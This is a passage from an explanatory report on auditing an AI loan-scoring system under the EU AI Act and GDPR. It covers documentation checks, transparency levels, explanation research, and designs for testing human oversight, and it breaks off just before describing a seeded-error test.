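| Complete | Does the technical documentation cover every heading of Annex IV? | The file, which the auditor marks against the list | Any heading is blank without a reason |
| Complete | Is there a log entry for every loan decision that the bank sent out in March? | The decision log and the mailing system's own record of letters | Any letter has no entry |
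| True | Are the model and cut-off in use the ones that the documents describe? | Version numbers in the March log, and the documents | Any entry has a different version |
| True | Does the officers' screen match the record of interface design? | The record, and officers working on the live screen while the auditor watches | The order, preselected answer or override steps differ |
| Usable | Using only the instructions, can a branch manager find how accurate the AI is for self-employed applicants? | Ten managers, each with ten minutes | Fewer than eight find the right figure |
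| Usable | Using only the bank's website, can a member of the public find out how to correct wrong data about themselves? | Twenty people who have never worked in a bank | Fewer than 16 describe the right steps |

The question about the log relies on Zhao's distinction between integrity and completeness. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered the entries in a log, but it can't reveal an event that the software never recorded. Zhao proposes comparing the log in both directions with a record that a different system writes. Suppose the bank's mailing system recorded 2,400 decision letters in March and the log contains 2,388 matching entries. Twelve decisions are then missing from the log, which the auditor couldn't have discovered by reading the log alone. A log entry with no letter is also worth following up, since an applicant may still be waiting for an answer.

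Zhao writes about AI agents, which act on their own, but the method suits the bank. Before looking at any records, the auditor fixes the policy and its version, the actions and period that the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict is then supported, contradicted or undecidable. In an invented teaching example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's own log shows that a user clicked to confirm, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of an approval. If that server's log is complete, this one email is enough to contradict the claim.

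The third verdict matters because records sometimes go missing. If the bank lost an hour of its log while moving to a new server, the auditor can't tell which version of the AI the officers used during that hour. The bank should lose marks for transparency, but the gap is not evidence that the officers lent badly. The auditor should name the missing record in the findings.

Documents usually become inaccurate because nobody updates them. For example, a provider updates the model and changes the test results in the technical file, but forgets the instructions that the bank's managers read. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend writing documentation throughout development and marking when it was last updated. They also note that the more thorough a document is, the harder it is to keep current. A rubric that rewards length will therefore make this problem worse. Shorter documents with fewer figures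 may well do better when the auditor compares them with the live system.

A correct document can still be useless to its reader. The instructions might report accuracy for self-employed applicants in a statistical table on page 212, using a measure no branch manager knows. Amironesei and Dunietz suggest separate versions for different audiences, though each extra version must be maintained, and they recommend user testing where it serves the organisation's aims. The auditor's reading test is a small user test. It needs a fixed question with a known right answer, because managers who are asked whether the instructions are clear may say yes out of politeness.

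### Levels of transparency

A pass or fail result also doesn't show how transparent a system is. IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineers' association IEEE, defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems, from 0 (none) to 5. It has separate levels for users, the general public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers in disputes. An organisation can use the levels to specify a new system or to assess an existing one. The levels for users are below, applied to the loan officers.

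| Level | What the user gets | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The score alone |
| 1 | Information on how the system works, with example scenarios | A manual with sample applications |
| 2 | Interactive training material | Practice on made-up applications |
| 3 | On request, an explanation of what the system has just done | A button that shows the reasons for a score |
| 4 | On request, an explanation of what the system would do in a given situation | A form in which officers change an income and see the new recommendation |
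| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs | Reasons that change with the file and the officer's experience |

Giving each group its own level keeps a good result for one group from hiding a bad result for another. The bank could be at level 4 for officers and level 0 for applicants, and an average of 2 would describe neither. The levels also give the bank a more concrete next step than "improve transparency."

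The levels still mainly measure what the system offers. The form at level 4 could return wrong answers, or be so slow that no officer opens it. A higher level also isn't always better for the person using the system. An officer with eight minutes per file may be better off with a good manual than with a stream of adaptive reasons. It would be sensible for the rubric to set and justify a target level for each group before the audit, then apply the tests of truth and usefulness to whatever the system offers at that level.

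### When the provider doesn't have the information

So far the software company has been able to answer any question about its own AI. Suppose its next version uses another developer's closed language model to read applicants' covering letters and adjust the score. The company is now a *downstream provider*, which builds a system on someone else's model. It remains responsible for the whole system's compliance, as Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues explain, but it doesn't know how the developer trained the model. They warn that the deployer and the people whom the system's output affects then lack information too, and that the deployer struggles to oversee the system as a result.

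The AI Act sets out the information required about general-purpose models in two annexes. Under Annex XII, the developer must give downstream providers enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to comply with their own duties, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. Annex XI describes a fuller file, which the developer gives to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, according to Fieldfisher's *Comparison of transparency requirements under the EU AI Act and GDPR*.

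| Information about the model | Software company (Annex XII) | Authorities (Annex XI) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Type and provenance of training data | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected the data and checked them for bias | No | Yes |
| Training methods and key design choices | No | Yes |
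| Computing power, training time and energy | No | Yes |

The row on selecting data and checking for bias is the difficult one for the bank. Annex IV requires the software company to describe in its technical documentation, where relevant, how the data "was obtained and selected". If an authority reads that as including the language model's data, the company must document something that Annex XII doesn't entitle it to know. The European Commission (2025) has published a code of practice with a chapter on documentation under Annexes XI and XII, but the code can't entitle the company to information that developers owe only to the authorities. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both sets of documentation unless their models pose systemic risk, though anyone can inspect and test such a model directly.

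Contracts can fill part of the gap. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment that postponed the high-risk deadlines, now explicitly includes suppliers of AI models in a rule on written agreements. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The rule leaves the details to the parties, and a small software company may have little power to negotiate with a large developer.

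Another part of the amendment has a good starting list for such a contract. If the bank turned a general-purpose chatbot into a credit-scoring tool, it would become the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider would then have to supply sufficient technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so the bank should read the terms before it starts.

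The software company should add two items to that list, advance notice of any change to the model and permission to show the documents to the bank and its auditor. Without notice, nobody downstream could keep documents accurate for the deployed version. An auditor could then ask, "Can the developer change the model without telling the software company?" and check the signed agreement for the answer. The system fails if the answer is yes or if there is no agreement.

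Testing can replace some of the missing information. The software company can run 1,000 old applications through the new version and measure its accuracy for self-employed applicants without knowing how the model was trained. It can also remove the covering letters and see how much the recommendations change. But testing can't show which data the developer rejected, or why. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for language models in the German public sector, says poor documentation shifts the burden of assessing risk from the provider to the institution that adopts the model. Here that institution is the bank, which has to pay for the extra tests.

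### What developers disclose when someone keeps score

The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows how much public information a downstream provider is likely to find about a foundation model, a large, general model on which others build products. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. Every indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good disclosure.

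Seven of the companies wrote their own reports. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two team members then independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator, and they agreed on 89.4%. They settled the other 138 by discussion and gave the companies a chance to respond, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

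The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclose the least about what a downstream provider can't find out by testing.

| Area | Indicators | Average points | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream: data, computing power, training methods | 34 | 9.2 | 27% |
| Model: properties, capabilities, risks, release | 30 | 13.8 | 46% |
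| Downstream: use, monitoring, policies | 36 | 17.8 | 49% |

Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, scored zero for disclosing information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture, according to the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Annex XII entitles a downstream provider in the EU to some of the information these companies withheld from the public. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model trained on a test's questions may score well without being good at the task, so the bank has reason to test with its own private files.

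The average fell from 58 in 2024, which Wan and colleagues treat as a decline in transparency. But their changes to the indicators weaken the comparison, since they replaced 55, left only nine unchanged and made several stricter. For example, earlier editions gave a point for any clear description of a model's capabilities, even one as broad as "text generation". The new indicator requires a list of the capabilities the developer specifically optimised for. Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed its computing power and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% to 30%.

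The scorers agreed closely, which suggests that a rubric should copy the index's format, with notes and an example for every question. However, the index awards points mostly for disclosure. A company can earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the party that has it. This is reasonable for an index and would also be useful at the bank, where the software company could name the model's developer. An auditor would still have to check that the information a company discloses is true of the model in use.

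For each company, the AI agent found information that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators, and it missed information that they had found on eight. It did best on details scattered across many pages and worst on details that required close reading of a few long documents. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so experts had to check its findings. The bank's auditor could use an agent to search the 400 pages for passages on each Annex IV heading, but should read those passages before marking any heading complete.

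## Explanations: what to mandate and whether they help

System documents describe how the AI works in general, while an explanation covers one decision, such as why the bank refused an applicant. Loan officers need explanations to judge whether a recommendation is right before they act on it, and refused applicants need them to understand the decision so that they can contest it. A rubric that requires only "explainability" mixes up these two needs.

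| | For the officer | For the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the decision | After the decision |
| Subject | The AI's recommendation | The bank's decision, including the officer's part in it |
| Main legal basis in the EU | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | AI Act, Article 86; GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 |
| Sign that it works | Officers correct the AI better with it than without it | Applicants can spot a mistake and get the bank to look again |

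The same explanation can reveal an error to one reader but not to another. "Monthly debt payments are too high for this income" may be enough for an applicant to realise that the bank has counted a car loan she paid off in May. The officer doesn't know about the car loan, so the explanation gives him no reason to doubt the recommendation.

### What a refused applicant can ask for

*Article 86*, in the European Commission's text, gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision based on a high-risk system's output. It covers the stand-alone uses in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of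 the decision. At the bank, a letter that explains only the AI's score isn't enough, because an officer made the decision.

The right was due to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The July amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, so lawyers may disagree about whether anyone can use Article 86 before those duties apply. A rubric can require the explanations in the meantime.

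Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, provides a similar one. The GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing. The bank would be taking a risk if it argued that this rule doesn't apply because its officers decide. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. Officers at both North and South went along with the AI in 920 of 1,000 cases, which might meet that test.

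In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU set out what the information must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and disclosed a score that showed very good credit, though the score behind the refusal evidently showed the opposite. An expert for the Austrian court wanted the company to hand over the formula, the value it had assigned to each factor, and a list of other scores from the surrounding year so that CK could check the calculation.

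The CJEU instead held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this. But the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case. Austria's rule that trade secrets generally defeat a request was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

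These provisions lead to audit questions that the bank can fail. The thresholds are invented.

| Legal point | Audit question | Evidence | Fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's role | Does the explanation state what the AI recommended and what the officer then did? | 50 explanations, next to the decision log | Any leaves out either |
| Main elements of the decision | Do the reasons match those that the officer recorded at the time? | The same 50 files | Any reason differs, or the officer recorded none |
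| Procedure actually applied | Does the explanation refer to the score that the bank used? | Scores in the letters and in the log | Any score differs |
| Concise and intelligible | Can readers name the data that counted against the applicant and a change that would have altered the result? | 20 people from outside banking, with one letter each | Fewer than 16 can |
| Ability to contest | After an applicant corrects wrong data, does someone decide the case again? | Ten past corrections | Any case has no new decision |
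| Trade secrets | When the provider objects to disclosure, does the disputed information go to an authority or court? | Correspondence on past requests | The bank simply refused any request |

The bank would probably fail the second question. Its officers type a reason only when they override the AI, so when they accept a recommendation to refuse, the file contains no human reason. Anyone who writes an explanation six weeks later has to guess what the officer was thinking. The simplest remedy is for officers to record a short reason for every refusal.

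*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that Article 86 explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Banks can consult the Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs' *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) on how to respond to a request for an explanation.

### One refusal, explained in four ways

Suppose the AI gives an applicant a score of 52, eight points below the cut-off. The bank could explain this score in any of the following forms. All figures in this example are invented.

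| Form | What it gives the reader | The refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much each input contributed to the output | "The average score is 66. Your debts took off 9 points, your income 3 and your repayment history 2." |
| Examples | Similar cases with similar outcomes | "Three earlier applicants with similar income and debts scored 49, 51 and 55." |
| Counterfactual | A small change to the input that would change the output | "If your debt payments were €600 a month instead of €900, you would have scored 61." |
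| Stated uncertainty | How likely the recommendation is to be right | "In tests, 70% of recommended refusals with scores from 50 to 59 were right." |

The counterfactual is closest to what the CJEU suggested. It is short and reveals nothing about the formula. But it can mislead an applicant who takes it as a promise, since an officer may still refuse a score of 61. It is also little use if nobody can make the change, such as being ten years older. The examples need care because they disclose information about other customers.

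Of the four forms, only stated uncertainty gives the officer direct information about whether the recommendation is right. The others describe how the AI arrived at it, so an officer can read that debts took off nine points without knowing whether the debt figure is correct.

Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, organise explanations by the questions people can ask: why, why not, what if, "how to be" (what would have to change to get a different outcome) and "how to still be" (what could change without affecting it). They also want an explanation to include its scope. Salary, for example, may be the key factor in a loan decision only while the other factors stay within a certain range. Their scoresheet is more demanding than ALTAI, which they note has just two questions on the subject: whether the organisation explained the system's decisions to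 users, and whether it keeps surveying users to check that they understand them. A bank could answer yes to both even if its explanations were false.

### Testing an explanation

An explanation should be *faithful*, meaning that it gives the real reasons for the output. Winikoff and colleagues point out that an invented explanation can be worse than none, because it misleads. There are good grounds for confidence that an explanation is faithful if software generates it directly from the model that made the recommendation, or from a log of what that model did. The risk is greater if the software uses a second, simpler model that imitates the first, because the two may disagree.

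The test they describe is to vary the stated reasons and see whether the system's behaviour changes. The bank's auditor could take 100 refusals with counterfactual explanations, make the change named in each explanation, and run the files again. If the system now recommends approving only 80, the other 20 applicants received false information. CK had no means of running this test herself, so an auditor can usefully run it for applicants. Feature attributions are harder to test this way. For example, debts may matter only when income is low, so changing one input at a time can rank the inputs differently from the explanation even when neither ranking is wrong.

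*Stability* means that similar cases get similar explanations. The auditor can add €10 to the monthly income in each of 100 files and count how often the main reason changes although the score hardly moves. Some changes will be legitimate, because a model may have a real threshold at that point. Running an identical file twice is a stricter test, and a language model that writes the explanations could well fail it. A system that gives every applicant the same false reason is also stable, so stability is worth little without faithfulness.

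The remaining test is whether officers do better with the explanation than without it. To run it, the auditor randomly assigns officers to two groups and shows explanations to only one. The auditor can then ask both groups to predict what the AI will recommend for new files, or have them decide cases in which some recommendations are wrong. These tasks measure different abilities, and oversight depends on the second. An officer who has learned that the AI counts debt against applicants will predict its recommendations well, but may be no better at noticing when the debt figure is out of date.

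### Whether explanations enable oversight

In their 2023 proposal, Mantri and Sasikumar assume that explanations help, writing that "explainability and transparency are necessary for human oversight". For the loan case, they support this with a 75% relevance rating for "explanation mandates", but that is a rating of a suggestion and doesn't measure any effect on loan officers. Explanations may not be necessary, since an officer who reads the file carefully can catch a wrong recommendation without knowing how the AI produced it.

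Better evidence existed at the time. Mantri and Sasikumar cite it as an example of interface design but don't mention what it found. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled results from nine articles. People who had an AI's advice with an explanation did 0.59 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.07 standard deviations better than people who had the advice alone (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30). The second comparison used 11 studies with 999 observations, too few to tell a small benefit from a small harm.

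Individual experiments had already shown why more explanation might not mean better oversight. Schemmer and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues and by van der Waa and colleagues as evidence that explanations can make people more likely to follow incorrect suggestions. Yet the van der Waa study, on diabetes decisions, also recorded the largest gain from explanations in the comparison. Both findings can hold because, if the AI is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more often will tend to raise their accuracy.

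Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (XAI means explainable AI), repeated the analysis with 27 articles. Across 7,706 participants, adding an explanation to the AI's advice improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. This time the effect was statistically significant, but it was larger in weaker studies, falling from 0.28 in those with a high risk of bias to 0.11 in those with some concerns and a non-significant 0.05 in those with a low risk. The form of the explanation made no clear difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, so counterfactuals, the form that suits applicants best, have no demonstrated value for the people making the decisions.

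In a November 2026 experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged the prices of used cars with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 would amount to about one point. One group saw only the AI's overall assessment. Others also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, or a written explanation, or both.

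| | Overall assessment only | Separate assessments and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice that participants followed | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice that participants overrode | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Right decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The group with the most information made more right decisions but caught a smaller share of the AI's errors. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the added information made people agree with the AI more often and didn't help them tell good advice from bad. Explanations alone look a little better. With them, people followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%. But there was no sign that explanations helped people find errors, since the share of wrong advice they overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could easily be chance.

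The gain depends on how accurate the AI is. Let $p$ be the share of its advice that is right. Going from the left column to the right changes the share of right decisions by

$$\Delta = 0.096\,p - 0.084\,(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.75$, this is a gain of about five percentage points. It becomes a loss when $p$ falls below about 0.47, assuming people behave the same way. If the bank's AI were that unreliable for some small group, perhaps recent immigrants with credit histories abroad, the additions to the screen would make decisions about that group worse while the bank's overall figures improved.

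The participants were members of the public judging used cars, and they would have done even better by following the AI every time. The result may not carry over to experienced loan officers, who have more to contribute, but it fits with other recent work. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared an AI's predictions alone with predictions plus explanations from a language model. Explanations increased reliance, and an exploratory analysis found that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Accuracy didn't meaningfully change. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered once after seeing the prediction and again after seeing the explanation. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 33.67% both times. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 64.81% to 62.04%, although the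 estimates are too imprecise to show a real decline.

Stated uncertainty has a stronger effect on behaviour. In an experiment on loan applications, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that the odds of relying on the AI were about 3.4 times as high when it displayed high confidence as when it displayed low confidence. The kind of AI assistance made no significant difference to accuracy. Most participants had little experience with loans, and people who know little about a subject may just follow the number. An auditor should therefore check that the displayed confidence matches how often the AI is right. If the bank's screen displays 90% confidence for each of 200 test files, the AI should be right on about 180 of them.

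Explanations can help people act on discrimination that an accuracy score would miss. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, a study on the website of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, participants acted as loan officers on real $10,000 loans. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised borrowers who were female or not white, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, participants sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. If the bank puts its explanations behind a button, the auditor should find out how often officers press it and what their pay depends on.

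### The case for better explanations

An average over dozens of explanation designs may be weak evidence of how well a good design works. Haag proposes that results depend on how well an explanation fits the task, but his data give this only limited support. After he removed five unusual results, the remaining studies differed little from one another, and the average effect was still just 0.10. If explanations were very effective for some common type of task, the remaining results should have varied more. His analysis excludes studies in which people received explanations after a task to learn from them, so explanations could still be valuable in training.

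The more convincing successes involve explanations that bring in something besides the AI's own reasoning. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested an algorithm that chose which analyses by a language model to show for each case, in tasks such as predicting a person's income. The algorithm tended to select supporting analyses when the AI was right and contradictory ones when it was wrong. People made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI more appropriately. The loan study above also found that explanations improved accuracy when they complemented participants' private information, although participants undervalued the explanations.

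Timing may matter as well. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes remedies for over-reliance that explain the AI from those that get people to consider the evidence for themselves. One remedy of the second kind is to have people decide before they see any advice, as *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) did in a loan-approval experiment. An officer who has already written down "approve" can compare that decision with the AI's refusal. According to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University found that real loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically. An explanation doesn't necessarily provide that encouragement.

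For the bank, this suggests using explanations that an officer can check against the file. "Debts took off nine points" is hard to check, but "The AI used debt payments of €900 a month from a credit report dated 3 March; the bank statement on page 4 shows €600" directs the officer to a possible error. Lee describes another option, a "calibration card" that summarises when the AI's predictions are reliable and when people should double-check them. One line about foreign credit histories on such a card might help an officer more than a detailed explanation of every score.

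### What a mandate should require

Organisations have a duty to explain decisions to applicants because people can't contest a decision they don't understand. This duty doesn't depend on whether these experiments show that explanations make loan officers more accurate. A mandate for applicants should therefore require a plain-language explanation of every refusal, covering the AI's role, the officer's reason, the data that mattered most and how to correct any errors in it. It should also require the organisation to test whether the explanations are faithful.

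For officers, a mandate should require evidence of a benefit and leave the form open. A rule that every screen must show feature attributions would oblige the bank to spend money on something that might increase over-reliance. The bank should instead compare officers who see its explanations with officers who don't, on the same files. An invented result might look like this:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
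|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations that officers overrode | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Right recommendations that officers overrode | 50 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Final decisions that were right | 910 of 1,000 | 930 of 1,000 |

The explanations improved the bank's decisions, which is a reasonable basis for keeping them. But they should receive no credit under oversight capability, because officers caught fewer of the AI's errors with them. To receive that credit, the bank would have to show that officers override more wrong recommendations without also rejecting many more right ones.

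Small banks will struggle to produce this evidence. Even with 240 participants, Mishra and colleagues could reliably detect only accuracy differences of about 3.7 percentage points or more, and a bank with 30 loan officers could detect only much larger ones. The software company could run the comparison across all the banks that use its product, provided their screens and rules are similar. If nobody has run it, the auditor should record that the benefit is unproven and give no credit for the explanations under oversight.

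## Oversight: testing whether people catch and stop wrong decisions

An overseer protects applicants only by stopping some of the AI's wrong recommendations, but organisations tend to offer evidence of other things. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. The chart shows who is responsible for catching errors, but not whether they catch them. To test that, an auditor has to give officers some wrong recommendations and see whether they stop them.

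### The legal duties

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider and the deployer. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The system must enable overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Ability under Article 14 | What this could mean at the bank |
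|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor its operation | Officers know that the AI handles foreign credit histories badly |
| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output ("automation bias") | Officers know that they are likely to accept a confident score |
| Interpret the output correctly | Officers know that a score of 61 is not a 61% chance of repayment |
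| Disregard, override or reverse the output | An officer can approve an applicant whom the AI would refuse |
| Interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure | Someone can take the AI out of use at every branch |

The second ability only requires officers to be aware of over-reliance. An officer can know about automation bias and still accept 90 out of 100 wrong recommendations. A rubric that copies the Act's wording will measure what officers know about over-reliance, but the auditor needs to know how often it happens.

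*Article 26*, also in the European Commission's text, requires the deployer, here the bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the bank has reason to think that the AI may present a risk even when officers follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend the system. The Act treats banks that comply with the governance rules in financial services law as meeting its separate duty to monitor the system, but they must still appoint capable overseers.

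*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) calls Article 14 a capability standard, since a person who is present but unable to override the AI doesn't satisfy it. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that a regulator can verify this capability no better than a client can. He says both see only procedures, such as assignments and training, which are a poor proxy for it. He is right about procedures but too pessimistic about verification, because an auditor who knows where the errors are can watch how officers handle them.

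Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank may have to show that the human part of a decision is real. The Article 29 Working Party, made up of the EU's data-protection authorities, interpreted this rule in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's regulator, the AEPD, applies the same test: oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the person must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. To make this test more practical, the Dutch regulator's July 2025 guidance requires assessors to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

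That regulator's fine of €824,990,000 against Uber, which France's regulator reported on 24 August 2026, concerned a much easier case. Uber's software suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French statement, says these were automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". The incidents date from 2018 to 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* says Uber has stopped the violations and has appealed. Since the Dutch regulator found no human review, it didn't have to decide how much review is enough, so the case gives the bank little guidance on officers who glance at a file and accept the recommendation. The SCHUFA judgment, on scores that a third party "draws strongly" on, is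 more relevant to them.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a person who works as a gate, without whom the process produces no decision, from one who works as a switch and can stop or change a process that would otherwise run by itself. They note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as calling for a gate, and argue that Article 14 calls for a switch with a real capacity to intervene. The bank's officers have both roles, since no letter goes out until an officer signs it and they are also supposed to correct the AI. An officer who signs every letter unread is still a gate, so a signature is little evidence that the officer corrects the AI, and an auditor has to test that separately.

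### Who oversees what

Some errors are hard for loan officers to catch. An officer who handles 15 files a day can't see that the AI has started refusing more self-employed applicants across the whole bank. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework from a 2025 research seminar, separates the *task layer* from the *oversight layer*. The task layer contains the job, the AI, the people who use it, such as loan officers, and the rules they work under. The oversight layer contains the people who monitor the task layer and intervene, along with their tools, rules and working conditions.

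One person can belong to both layers. A loan officer is in the task layer when using the score to make a decision and in the oversight layer when checking whether the score is wrong. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three kinds, which the table applies to the invented bank.

| Kind | What the overseers do | Person at the bank | Audit question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Correct single outputs before they do harm | Loan officer | In a test with known errors, what share of the wrong recommendations did officers override? |
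| Systemic | Watch results in aggregate, and retrain or redesign the system | Analyst who reviews monthly figures | If the auditor lowers every self-employed applicant's score by five points in a copy of the figures, does the analyst report it? |
| Compliance | Enforce legal and contractual duties | Compliance officer | How many days did the last five upheld complaints take to reach someone who can suspend the AI? |

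The analyst's question applies the idea of a seeded error to a spreadsheet. It takes an afternoon and covers a kind of failure that no test of the loan officers could reveal.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and reaching joint performance better than either the person or the AI alone. The rest of the tests here concern the second. (Joint performance belongs under real-world performance.)

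### Five preconditions as audit questions

A low catch rate doesn't show what went wrong. The officers may never have seen the evidence of an error, or they may have seen it but lacked the authority to act. Gaube and colleagues list three preconditions for monitoring and two for intervention, and an auditor can test each one. The evidence and thresholds below are invented.

| Precondition | Audit question | Evidence | Fails if |
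|---|---|---|---|
| Information is available | Could an officer find the error from the screen and the file? | 40 wrong recommendations, which a senior lender checks with unlimited time | The evidence is missing in more than four |
| Officers detect it | In what share of these files do officers mark the item that doesn't fit? | An exercise in which officers mark problems without deciding the case | Under 70% |
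| Officers interpret it correctly | Once someone points out the item, do officers know whether it makes the recommendation wrong? | The same files, with the item highlighted, among others with harmless oddities | Under 80% right |
| Officers are capable of intervening | Do officers' targets or appraisals count overrides or slow files against them? | Bonus rules, appraisal forms and private interviews | Any rule does |
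| Intervention is feasible | How much longer does an override take than an acceptance? | Timed trials on the live screen | More than two minutes |

Gaube and colleagues treat capability as more than permission, including skill, situation awareness, coordination with other overseers, and willingness, which depends partly on how responsible the person feels. They warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting the AI's output quickly. An officer who has full authority to override the AI but loses a bonus for finishing fewer files has an incentive to accept more recommendations.

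Feasibility depends on the kind of oversight. Two minutes is a reasonable limit for correcting one loan decision, but taking the AI out of use at every branch may require a fallback procedure and extra staff. The auditor should ask to see the bank do this, because a stop procedure that nobody has rehearsed may not work.

### What the template revealed about hiring

Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template for documenting who oversees a system, with what tools and authority. They filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, an AI trained on data from 1,000 earlier applicants transcribes recorded video interviews and scores each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for people whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their scores.

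Three roles share oversight. A hiring manager decides whether each applicant's score is fit to use, with help from a tool that warns of transcription errors. A technician monitors benchmarks and fairness measures for whole groups. Compliance officers judge whether reported problems are fairness problems. Filling in the template revealed a risk that two of these overseers would each leave a problem to the other.

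The completed form shows how this could happen. The technician and the compliance officers can both stop the AI, but the form sets no threshold at which either must, and it instructs all the overseers to use their own training and discretion. Suppose the scores of applicants with a particular accent fall for three weeks. The technician could reasonably warn compliance and wait, while compliance waits for the technician to find out whether the cause is technical. An auditor should therefore ask which named person must act, at what figure and by what deadline. At the bank, for example, the analyst might have to suspend the AI within one working day if approvals for any group fall by more than ten percentage points without a known cause.

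The template's own designers produced the four cases as illustrations and report no comparison with another method. The cases are good evidence that the template can prompt useful questions, but whether it improves oversight is still unknown.

### Running a seeded-error test

The template describes how oversight should work, and a seeded-error test measures whether officers catch mistakes. At a bank, an auditor could run one as follows:

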